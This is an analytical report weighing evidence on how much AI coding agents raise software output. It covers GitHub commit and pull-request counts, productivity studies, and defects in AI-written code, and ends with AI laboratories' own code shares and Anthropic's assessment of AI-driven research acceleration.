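Counting by larger units tends to give larger shares, because one trace of an agent is enough to mark the whole unit. If a project has ten pull requests of ten commits each, and an agent made one commit in each of four pull requests, the agent contributed to 4% of the commits, 40% of the pull requests and 100% of the projects. None of the counts in the table is by line or function, so the classifier's 29% for Python functions can't be compared directly with them.

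Agents also change how much work each commit or push represents. Xataka's *GitHub ha tenido que hacer algo a gran escala* (2026) describes how an agent may push several rounds of changes for what ends up as one improvement. Replit's agent saves a commit after each user prompt, according to Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026). New repositories with an agent configuration file averaged eight times as many commits in 2026 as those without, but their developers did not necessarily get eight times as much done. They may have chosen agents for their busiest projects, and an agent may split the same work into more commits.

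Outsiders can't count activity in private repositories, which received 81.5% of contributions in 2025, according to GitHub. Amplifying's tracker found about 2.1 million agent-marked pull requests in one week of late October, or roughly 9 million a month. GitHub had counted 110 million agent pull requests in September, so the tracker seems to miss more than nine tenths of them, because they are either in private repositories or have no public mark.

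Companies that sell tools to software teams have some data from private repositories, usually those of their own customers. Jellyfish (2026), one such company, reports that agents open nearly half of the pull requests at the firms that have adopted AI most heavily. This is close to GitHub's figure, but these firms are by definition unusual, so the agreement is weak evidence for that figure.

Even within *Octoverse 2026*, the share depends heavily on the definition. GitHub sorted a sample of public repositories by industry and measured the share of pull requests that agents had opened. The highest was about 9%, in construction, compared with 40% for the whole platform. But the sample includes only public repositories and goes back to projects from 2022. The 40% also measures how many pull requests agents drafted, not how many they opened, and a developer can have an agent draft a pull request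 and then open it personally.

### The claim of fourteenfold growth

In April 2026, GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, said developers had made 1 billion commits in 2025 and were now making 275 million a week. Claw Times (2026) quotes him as saying this was "on pace for 14 billion this year if growth remains linear". Other news sites, including DonanımHaber in *Yapay zeka tsunamisi GitHub’ı vurdu* (2026), presented this as a fourteenfold increase in one year and attributed much of it to AI agents.

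But *Octoverse 2026* puts the number of commits in 2025 at 12.9 billion, an average of about 248 million a week. If Daigle's weekly figure measures the same thing, weekly commits in April 2026 were about 11% above the 2025 average, not fourteen times as high.

The "1 billion" probably counts pushes rather than all commits. A push is an upload to GitHub that can contain one or more commits. GitHub's 2025 report gives 986 million commits for the year, but elsewhere it gives an average of 82.19 million code pushes a month, which adds up to the same 986 million over twelve months. *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* (Williams, 2025) also describes the 986 million as pushes.

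The 2025 report covers only public activity unless it states otherwise, while the later totals include private repositories. Under30CEO's *Agentic Coding Boom* (2026) reproduces GitHub's revised 2025 totals of 6.7 billion pushes and 12.9 billion commits. Adding private repositories would therefore multiply the 986 million pushes by about 6.8, and counting commits instead of pushes would multiply the result by another 1.9. Together these would account for the whole 13-fold gap between the two reports. Public activity would then make up about 15% of pushes, which is fairly close to the 18.5% public share of contributions that GitHub reported.

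The fourteenfold claim thus seems to compare public pushes in 2025 with public and private commits in 2026. GitHub has not confirmed this, but the numbers fit too closely to be a coincidence.

Growth since then has been fast even when measured in consistent units. Between the 2025 and 2026 reports, commits grew by a factor of 2.7, from 12.9 billion to 34.3 billion. Pushes grew by the same factor, and merged pull requests grew by a factor of 2.4, from 538 million to 1.3 billion. Most of the increase came late in that period. *AI coding boom puts pressure on infrastructure as platforms expand capacity* (Kumari, 2026) reports 7.38 billion commits for September 2026 alone, more than five times as many as a year earlier.

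The monthly figures are still hard to reconcile with the yearly total. Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months* reports that, after an outage in August, GitHub said monthly commits had grown from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion. If commits were rising throughout the year, counting 1.4 billion for every month from October to April and 2.9 billion for every month from May to August overestimates the total for those months. Adding September's 7.4 billion still gives only 28.8 billion for the year, 5.5 billion short of the published 34.3 billion. GitHub may have changed what it counts between August and the annual report. If so, some of the apparent jump from 2.9 billion to 7.4 billion commits in a single month comes from the new counting method and not from agents.

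## Does more machine-written code mean more working software?

GitHub's totals measure activity, which can grow for reasons that have little to do with useful software. An agent may write 60 lines for a function that a person would have written in 20. Someone may build an app that nobody opens. If an agent's change breaks something and another change fixes it, the project gains two commits but works no better than if the first had been right. A developer who saves two hours of typing may also spend them reading the agent's code. Evidence for coding uplift, the second link in the chain, therefore has to cover what happens to code after it is committed.

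### From lines of code to releases

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers between 2022 and 2026. It measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases, which are packaged, numbered versions of a program. It combined public GitHub data with internal Microsoft records to identify when each developer started using an AI tool.

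They compared each of these developers with someone who had been similarly active in the same week one year earlier, because someone from the same year might have been using AI privately. People also often try a new tool when they are busy, which can make any tool look effective. To measure this effect, the team ran the same analysis on two tools without AI, a paid GitHub subscription and the packaging tool Docker. Commits jumped after people adopted either one, but the subscription's effect faded and Docker's settled at 23%. For coding agents that work alongside the developer, the effect settled at 109%.

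The tools fall into three generations. Autocomplete suggests code as a programmer types, interactive agents write and edit code while the developer watches, and autonomous agents take a task away and come back with a pull request. Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of all three:

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, compared with no AI |
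|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | (cannot publish releases) | 1.3 times |

Developers made about 180% more commits but only 30% more releases. Wordier code probably explains part of the large increase in lines, but it can't explain why releases grew so much less than commits. The average commit didn't get shorter, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller commits.

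The authors' explanation is that people still have to do part of the work at each stage, such as deciding which changes belong together or whether a version is ready. They express this with an elasticity of substitution, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are only useful in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. The team's estimate is 0.25, which is close to that extreme. In the standard formula, with human effort held constant and the weight of 0.75 that the team estimated for the output of the previous stage, this gives:

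output of a stage = (0.75 × X⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Here X is the previous stage's output as a multiple of its old level, and the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. Autocomplete raised lines of code to 3.28 times their old level. For files, the formula gives 1.54 times the old level, and the team observed 1.51. Using 1.54 as the next X gives 1.30 for commits, and three more rounds give a 9% increase in releases, compared with an observed 10%. If the number of lines were infinite, X⁻³ would be zero and files would rise by only 59%.

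This ceiling applies to a tool that only helps with writing code, which is why the team used autocomplete to estimate it. The formula predicts only about a third of the extra files, commits and pull requests that developers produced with interactive agents, probably because these agents also help with the later stages. The limit therefore depends on which stages still need a person, which has already changed once.

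The 180% is also easy to misread because it is an average of individual developers' percentage increases. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. Their average increase is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. In the real data, interactive agents likewise raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. This averaging may partly explain why the autocomplete effect is ten times the 3.6% that Daniotti and colleagues estimated for AI use up to 2024. It can't fully explain the difference, because autocomplete raised commits by 21% even among the most active quarter.

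The release figure has the opposite problem, because the 30% excludes anyone who published a first program thanks to AI. A percentage increase from zero is undefined, so the team had to drop everyone who had published no release in the eleven weeks before adopting the tool. That left 2,800 Claude Code users, compared with 17,346 for commits.

### Do people use the extra software?

Demirer and colleagues also counted new programs in app stores. Apple's store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by the middle of 2026. New apps on Google Play began a modest recovery after a long decline, while SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, showed no acceleration.

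But people did not use more new software. In all three stores with data on ratings or downloads, the total that each month's new apps received in their first three months was flat or falling. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%, and the share of new Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%.

Demirer and colleagues conclude that most of the additional apps reach hardly anyone, but the number of apps with some audience need not have fallen. If the number of new apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings drops from 21% to 14%, the number above that mark still grows by a third. Demirer and colleagues also can't tell whether the additional apps are worse or whether people have no more time for apps than before.

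Downloads are also a poor measure of the code that matters most for AI progress. A program that prepares training data may be very valuable even if only five people use it. The study leaves out this kind of internal software, so the flat downloads are better evidence about consumer apps than about research tools.

### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed the development staff a goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 of the company's developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

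Not all of that increase is due to AI. Developers started using the tools in different months, so the researchers could compare each person's change in output with that of colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. This removes anything that affected the whole company at once, including the target. Their main estimate is 1.46 times as many pull requests. The gain came slowly, with about 12% when a developer started using AI and the rest as use accumulated.

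Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain. Some of the later gain may arise because developers who get a lot done accumulate more AI use, rather than because AI makes them more productive. He and colleagues also used several methods to estimate a single average effect of adoption. Their estimates ranged from about 14% to 42%, and one of the lower ones was not statistically significant. They are more confident that AI raised output than about how much it did.

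A public target also tempts people to game it, for example by splitting one change into two. This doesn't seem to have happened much, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain. At the level of AI use in April 2026, developers made an estimated 2.1 times as many pull requests for new features and 2.6 times as many for bug fixes. The increase in bug fixes is hard to interpret because some may repair defects that AI had recently introduced, and the researchers had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

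He and colleagues describe their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average, because few companies offer conditions as good as the one they studied, which was enthusiastic about AI, put no limit on what developers could spend on the tools and had many new repositories. Its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but the 12% increase in older ones was too small to distinguish from no effect.

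The gains may have grown over time because people got more practice or because the models improved. The difference matters because practice levels off eventually, while better models could keep raising the uplift. He and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations. When they tested an invented model release in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues looked only at people who had adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. This group's gain in commits was stable for months, then rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out. That suggests better models were the main cause, although the evidence is a single jump in a single group.

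### Felt speed and measured speed

The small gain in older repositories is consistent with an earlier experiment by METR, a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to work on 246 tasks in mature projects that they had known for five years on average. They randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. If the developers had chosen for themselves, they would have used AI mostly where they expected it to help, and the comparison would have overstated the tools' benefit.

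Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. At those rates, a task that needed 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and the developers thought it had taken 80.

The experiment ran from February to June 2025, and participants mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Its result on speed is now about old tools, and even then it applied to experts working in code they knew very well. The gap of 39 percentage points between how much faster programmers felt and their measured change in speed is likely to stay relevant for longer, and it is a reason to be careful with any survey in which programmers estimate their own gains, and possibly with one's own impressions too.

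METR started a larger experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten developers from the first experiment and by 4% for the 47 new ones. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

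The larger problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand, and one avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Another finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed many of the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away others.

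Task times also became unreliable, because a developer who works on something else while an agent runs has no obvious way to say how long the agent's task took. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than the measured one, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It estimates a speedup of about 20%, using assumptions deliberately chosen to favor a high estimate.

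### Who reads all this code?

If writing gets faster and reviewing doesn't, unreviewed code piles up. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. Careful human reviews did not get faster. Among pull requests that received one, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to merge in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

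Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have fewer options, because they can't hire reviewers and many contributors are strangers. An agent can produce a plausible pull request in minutes, but the maintainer still has to check whether it is any good. Help Net Security's *Open-source collaboration is growing worldwide and putting pressure on maintainers* reports that code pushes and pull requests to public repositories in other economies grew by 16% between the last quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, the second-fastest quarterly growth since 2020. Ashley Wolf, who directs GitHub's open-source programs, has called the situation the "Eternal September of Open Source", a reference to the point when a constant stream of newcomers changes an online community. GitHub now lets maintainers limit how many pull requests an outsider can have open at once, or turn them off entirely.

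These figures don't separate AI-written contributions from others, and some of the growth surely comes from more people contributing. Still, the strain on maintainers is what one would expect when contributing gets much easier but reviewing doesn't.

### Defects in AI-written commits

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) looked for problems in the code itself. It analysed about 302,600 commits marked as AI-assisted, from 6,299 popular GitHub repositories. The study ran automatic code checkers on the files before and after each commit to find the problems it had added or removed, then checked whether the added problems were still present in the latest version of the project.

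About 9.1% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and those that did introduced 17.5 on average. Most of the problems, 89.3%, were "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily break it. Another 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail, and 4.7% were security risks. In one case, GitHub Copilot replaced a number in an Intel project with a named constant but never defined it. The program crashed when it reached that line, and the maintainer took three weeks to fix it.

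The AI commits also cleaned up existing code, removing slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748). But they added more errors than they removed, and about 1.5 times as many security risks as they removed. This difference seems plausible, because a code smell such as an unused variable is visible in a single file, while an error often depends on code somewhere else.

Of the problems the team could track, 22.7% remained in the latest version. The share was 21.3% for problems less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Although the groups contain different commits, the similar shares suggest that developers tend to remove a problem early or not at all.

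The study's main weakness is that it has no comparable set of human-written commits. People also leave unused variables behind, and we can't tell from the 9.1% rate whether they would have done better. The checkers also make mistakes. Two of the researchers reviewed a sample by hand and found that about 14% of the reported problems were false alarms. The study shows that AI-written code adds to future maintenance work, but not that it adds more per commit than human code does. However, if developers make two or three times as many commits, the total maintenance work can grow even when the rate per commit stays the same.

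Human attention may not remain the limit, because newer agents also review and test code. The rising merge rate for agents' pull requests on GitHub is consistent with this. At He's company, changes were not undone more often as AI took over reviewing. AI-written pull requests were also no more likely to be followed by a bug fix than by a new feature, once the researchers allowed for how busy the developers were.

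The reply is reasonable, but merge rates support it only weakly, since a merge doesn't show that a person has read the change. The merge rate at the company He and colleagues studied fell from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat. Undone changes are better evidence because they reflect what happened after the merge, but they mostly reveal failures that people notice quickly. He and colleagues therefore claim only that there was no sudden drop in quality. Code that slowly gets harder to work on would not show up in their data, and researchers have only begun to test how many defects AI reviewers catch.

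### How much faster is programming with AI?

Estimates of coding uplift also depend on what people would have done without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimate of how much AI multiplied the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2, depending on the wording of the question. Both answers can be true if, for example, a researcher uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but might not have built it at all without AI.

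The same problem affects estimates that start from finished work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to judge how long an experienced engineer would have needed for tasks that seven METR staff had done with Claude Code. It estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times and considers this a soft upper limit on the real uplift. Epoch AI points out about a similar estimate that engineers without AI would build less or build something else, rather than reproduce the same output by hand. For related reasons, METR researcher Kwa (2026) does not treat an eightfold increase in merged code per day at Anthropic as an eightfold increase in research.

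With time savings converted into speed, so that 1 means no change, the main results are:

| Who | What the researchers measured | Period | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in mature open-source projects (Becker and colleagues) | Speed on their own tasks | February to June 2025 | 0.84 |
| Open-source developers (METR's follow-up) | Speed on their own tasks | From August 2025 | 1.22 (returning), 1.04 (new) |
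| Developers at one AI-friendly company (He and colleagues) | Pull requests | To April 2026 | 1.46 |
| GitHub users who adopted AI tools (Demirer and colleagues) | Releases | 2022 to early 2026 | 1.3 |
| The same GitHub users | Commits | 2022 to early 2026 | 2.8 |
| Technical workers (METR's survey) | Value of their work, by their own estimate | February to April 2026 | 1.4 to 2 |

For developers with several months of practice, a generous budget and fairly new code, an uplift of about 1.5 is a reasonable central estimate, and 2 is possible. For experts working in old, familiar code, measurements range from a slowdown to roughly 1.2. However, the low end comes from outdated tools, and the high end comes from an experiment that probably underestimates the gain. Occasional programmers show the largest percentage increases in commits, and managers at He's company opened about 86% more pull requests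 after adopting AI. Both groups started from a low level, though, and it is unclear how much their extra code is worth.

None of these measurements supports a fivefold or tenfold uplift for finished software. They also don't cover tools released after April 2026, and if better models were the main reason for the earlier gains, the current figures are probably higher. Engineers at AI companies are likely to be near the top of the range because they have early access to the best models and write a lot of new code.

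## How much of the AI laboratories' own code do AI systems write?

Most software, such as a hotel's booking system, has no effect on how fast AI improves. But if an agent makes an AI company's training program 5% faster, every later training run takes less computing time, which the company can use for more experiments. Only a few companies own the programs that train frontier models, and they keep nearly all of them in private repositories, so the public averages are a poor guide to how much of that code AI writes.

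These companies also use their best models before anyone else can. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic had three internal models better than any the public had seen. If better models make AI research faster, the effect should appear inside these companies first.

Not all of the laboratories' code is for building AI, though. Google's engineers also work on Gmail and Maps, and Anthropic's engineers also work on the Claude apps. None of the companies' published figures separates the code that trains and tests models from the rest.

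### The companies' own figures

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code. The share reached about 50% in the autumn of 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Pichai counts new code that AI generates and engineers approve. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at 80% in a 2026 interview. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites both men to support its claim that AI writes at least 75% of new code at the leading laboratories.

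Anthropic defines the share more precisely, as the percentage of lines merged into its production code that it can attribute to Claude. That share was in the low single digits before the company released a preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and more than 80% in May 2026.

Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code, which a researcher may run once and throw away. Anthropic considers its 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of the lines Claude writes, and because the remaining lines include files that ordinary programs generate automatically rather than code written by people.

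| Company | Date | What the company counts | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | October 2024 | New code | Over 25% |
| Google | Autumn 2025 | New code | About 50% |
| Google | April 2026 | New code that engineers approved | 75% |
| OpenAI | 2026 | The company's code, not further defined | 80% |
| Anthropic | Before February 2025 | Lines merged into production | Low single digits |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | Lines merged into production | Over 80% |
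| Anthropic | By mid-2026 | All code, including scripts and experiments | 90% or more |

All these figures are self-reported, and no company has published enough detail for an outsider to repeat the count. All three companies also sell AI coding tools, so a high share is good advertising. Google's figures are the hardest to interpret, because "AI-generated" could cover both the rest of a line that a developer accepted as a suggestion and a finished feature that an agent wrote. Between 2024 and 2026 the tools moved from completing lines towards writing whole features, so the rise from 25% to 75% may understate how much the work changed.

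### Amodei's forecast of 90%

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted at a Council on Foreign Relations event that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months (June to September 2025) and essentially all of it in twelve (March 2026). He expected programmers to still decide what a program should do and how to design it.

He did not specify whose code he meant, and whether his forecast was right depends on that. For software in general, it was wrong. In October 2025, 2% of pull requests in a million critical open-source repositories showed traces of AI agents. In March 2026, GitHub detected that agents had written the first draft of 17% of pull requests, public and private. Both counts miss a good deal of AI use, but correcting for that could not plausibly bring either near 90%.

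His forecast was much closer for Anthropic's own code. On the stricter measure, the company reported "more than 80%" eight months after the later end of his range, so he missed unless the true share was well above 80%. On the broader measure, he can claim that Claude reached 90%, but Anthropic has not published how it made that estimate or when the share reached 90%. The second half of the forecast was wrong for Anthropic too, unless AI wrote nearly all the unattributed lines.

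Still, Claude's share of Anthropic's code had been in the low single digits until shortly before he spoke. Fourteen months later it was 80%, which few people would have guessed by extrapolating from the earlier figure.

### What is an 80% share worth?

Anthropic has published several measures of how much AI helps it, and they get smaller as they get closer to AI progress.

| Measure | Result | Compared with | Date |
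|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's share of merged lines | Over 80% | | May 2026 |
| Merged lines per engineer per day | 8 times | 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Output, by staff's own estimate | 4 times | The same projects without AI | March 2026 |
| Pace of model improvement | At least 1.5 times, but no sustained doubling due to AI | Earlier pace | September 2026 |

Engineers each merged eight times as much code as in 2024, so Claude can't just have been typing what they would otherwise have typed themselves. People wrote nearly all of Anthropic's code in 2024. If engineers still typed as much as they did then and Claude wrote the rest, Claude's share would be 87.5%. If its share was exactly 80%, the remaining code would amount to 1.6 times the company's total output per engineer in 2024. People are very unlikely to be typing more than before, and one employee told the company in 2026 that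 they had written no code for about five months. Claude or ordinary programs therefore probably produced much of the code not attributed to Claude, and people likely type well below 20% of the lines.

Useful output has risen by much less than the eightfold rise in lines of code. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 it made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic would hardly have assigned someone to them for four years, so Claude didn't save anyone four years of work.

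Kwa has a formula for how much of the extra code turns into extra output for a researcher, who also has to read, plan and interpret results:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

U is the factor by which the researcher's output increases, g is the coding uplift, and β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of everything else. The formula assumes that researchers divide their time optimally both before and after they get AI.

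Suppose a researcher used to spend 40% of her time coding, and σ is 1, which simplifies the formula to U = g^β. If she now produces eight times as much code, her coding uplift is 8, and she gets 8^0.4, or about 2.3, times as much done. If she had spent only 20% of her time coding, she would get about 1.5 times as much done.

Once the amount of code is known, σ, the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work, has little effect on the estimate of an engineer's total output. If σ is 0.5 and she spent 40% of her time coding, she would have to become about 29 times as productive at coding for eight times as much code to be worth writing, but her total output would rise only 2.2-fold. The estimate depends far more on the share of her time that originally went to coding. It is probably too high, because it assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one.

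The fourfold figure comes from a March 2026 survey in which Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to estimate their own output with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, so it excludes work like the 800 fixes.

The figure of 4 may reflect wishful thinking. Developers in METR's 2025 experiment believed that AI had made them faster when it had made them slower, and Anthropic cites METR's research as a reason to expect that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had "significant issues" with how Anthropic interpreted an earlier staff survey, including its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

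Later estimates by Anthropic's staff make the problem more obvious. In November 2025, wunan, on the forum LessWrong, shared a median estimate among heavy users of Claude Opus 4.5 that AI made them 2 times as productive. By the autumn of 2026, employees who used the company's best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The 12 is an average from informal polls and interviews, so it isn't strictly comparable with the earlier medians. But if staff had really become six times as productive in a year, their models should have improved very quickly, and the best outside estimate is that they improved about twice as fast as before.

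### How much uplift would double the pace?

Increases in a researcher's output normally don't translate fully into faster progress, because experiments have to wait for chips and many fail. People disagree sharply about how much is lost. Anthropic estimated in the spring that for AI to double the company's overall pace through staff productivity, the uplift would have to be roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed.

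Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. Its author guesses that research staff would need to work about five times as fast to double the rate of progress, and thinks a model by the forecasting group AI Futures Project would imply about eight times. By his guess, a true fourfold gain in March would already have nearly doubled Anthropic's progress. He therefore doubts the gain was real, and says that if he believed it, his timelines would be radically shorter.

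Later evidence favours Redwood's estimate. By October the pace seems to have roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, while staff were reporting a twelvefold gain. If they exaggerated, as people usually do in such surveys, the gain needed to double the pace was less than twelvefold. The estimate that doubling would take a fortyfold gain now looks much too high, although part of the speedup had other causes.

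### Has the pace of progress doubled?

Anthropic has a formal test for this question in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the test. A doubling means as much progress in one year as two years would bring at the baseline pace. Anthropic compares the current pace with both the pace it would expect if AI contributed little to research and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

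A doubling in the pace of progress meets the threshold in Anthropic's policy only if automated research or engineering, rather than more staff or more chips, plausibly explains a substantial part of it. The trend must also seem likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The policy distinguishes doubling the pace of progress from doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic can also cross the threshold with a single model that could replace all its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost.

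In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. It was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 had come from something other than AI, but believed that its models had become a key factor in keeping progress fast. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the company's estimate was at least 1.5 in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in a later one. (A system card is the document on a model's abilities and risks that a company publishes with it.)

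Outside evaluators thought the threshold was closer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed it. Zinner notes that, by METR's calculation, the unredacted figures in the August report implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

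METR also spent about eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. Its main evidence included the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Globaia, a website that tracks AI trends, reports that Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. That is 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). From all its evidence, METR estimated a factor of about 2, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

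METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup in October 2026. If the total speedup is a factor of 2, AI alone would account for a factor of about 1.7 (2 to the power of 0.8).

The doubling warrants caution because it depends on unreleased models. Zvi grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump with Mythos followed by the old rate of progress. When METR added other companies' models to the trend, the factor dropped to 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks. The scores also reflect well-specified tasks, and performance on messier work may have improved less.

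The ratio could also understate the total effect of AI. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, when Anthropic's researchers were already using AI, and a baseline without any AI help might have been slower.

Readers can't settle this themselves because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as the most informative. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR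 does not accept payment for its evaluations but gets free access to AI companies' models.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced, in a filing for its stock market listing, that it had met the threshold, which supersedes its September position. The policy lets Anthropic act on a doubling that it expects, and the company based its determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects of future models. It did not claim to have measured a doubling. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

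Relying on expectations makes sense for an early warning, because the research behind an acceleration is already finished by the time it shows up in benchmark scores. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. But as Zinner points out, outsiders have the conclusion without the forecasts behind it.

### How much of its research does Claude lead?

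The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure most of what researchers do. Anthropic therefore divided its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to repairing a broken training run, and rated each one monthly on Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. At level 4, Claude "leads" a task while a person still supervises and approves the work, and at level 3 it "collaborates" under closer human direction.

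| Month in 2026 | Share of work that Claude leads |
|---|---|
| February | Under 1% |
| March | 1% |
| April | 3% |
| May | 12% |
| June | 14% |
| July | 22% |
| August | 26% |

In May, Claude wrote more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code and led 12% of its research and development. The two percentages have different units, but together they show that a company can automate most of its coding while people still direct most of its research and development. By August, Claude was collaborating on or leading more than 90% of that work, and people still took part in all of it.

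The main weakness of the index is that Claude made the ratings. Anthropic compared them with its staff's ratings, and Globaia gives the results. Claude and a staff member chose the same level 59% of the time and were within one level of each other 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task chose the same level only 35% of the time. So Claude's ratings are not unusually erratic, but the levels are vague enough that people often disagree about them.

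The 97% figure offers limited reassurance because "leads" and "collaborates" are only one level apart. If Claude had rated every task in the 26% one level too high, the true share that Claude leads would be zero, yet all of those ratings would still be within one level of the truth. Nothing suggests an error that large, but the check could miss a smaller bias of the same kind. If that bias were stable, it would distort the trend less than the 26% itself, because Claude would have rated tasks too high in February as well.

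The cut-off also explains part of the steep rise. If many tasks are just below level 4, a modest improvement in the model can raise many of them to that level within a few months. The share that Claude leads would then grow much faster than its actual contribution. The index also does not measure speed, because an agent can lead a task that a person would have finished just as quickly.

### AI organisations' public repositories

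The closest thing to an independent check is an October 2026 study by Bodkin and colleagues. They couldn't see the laboratories' internal code either, so they examined 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the three quarters from October 2025 to June 2026.

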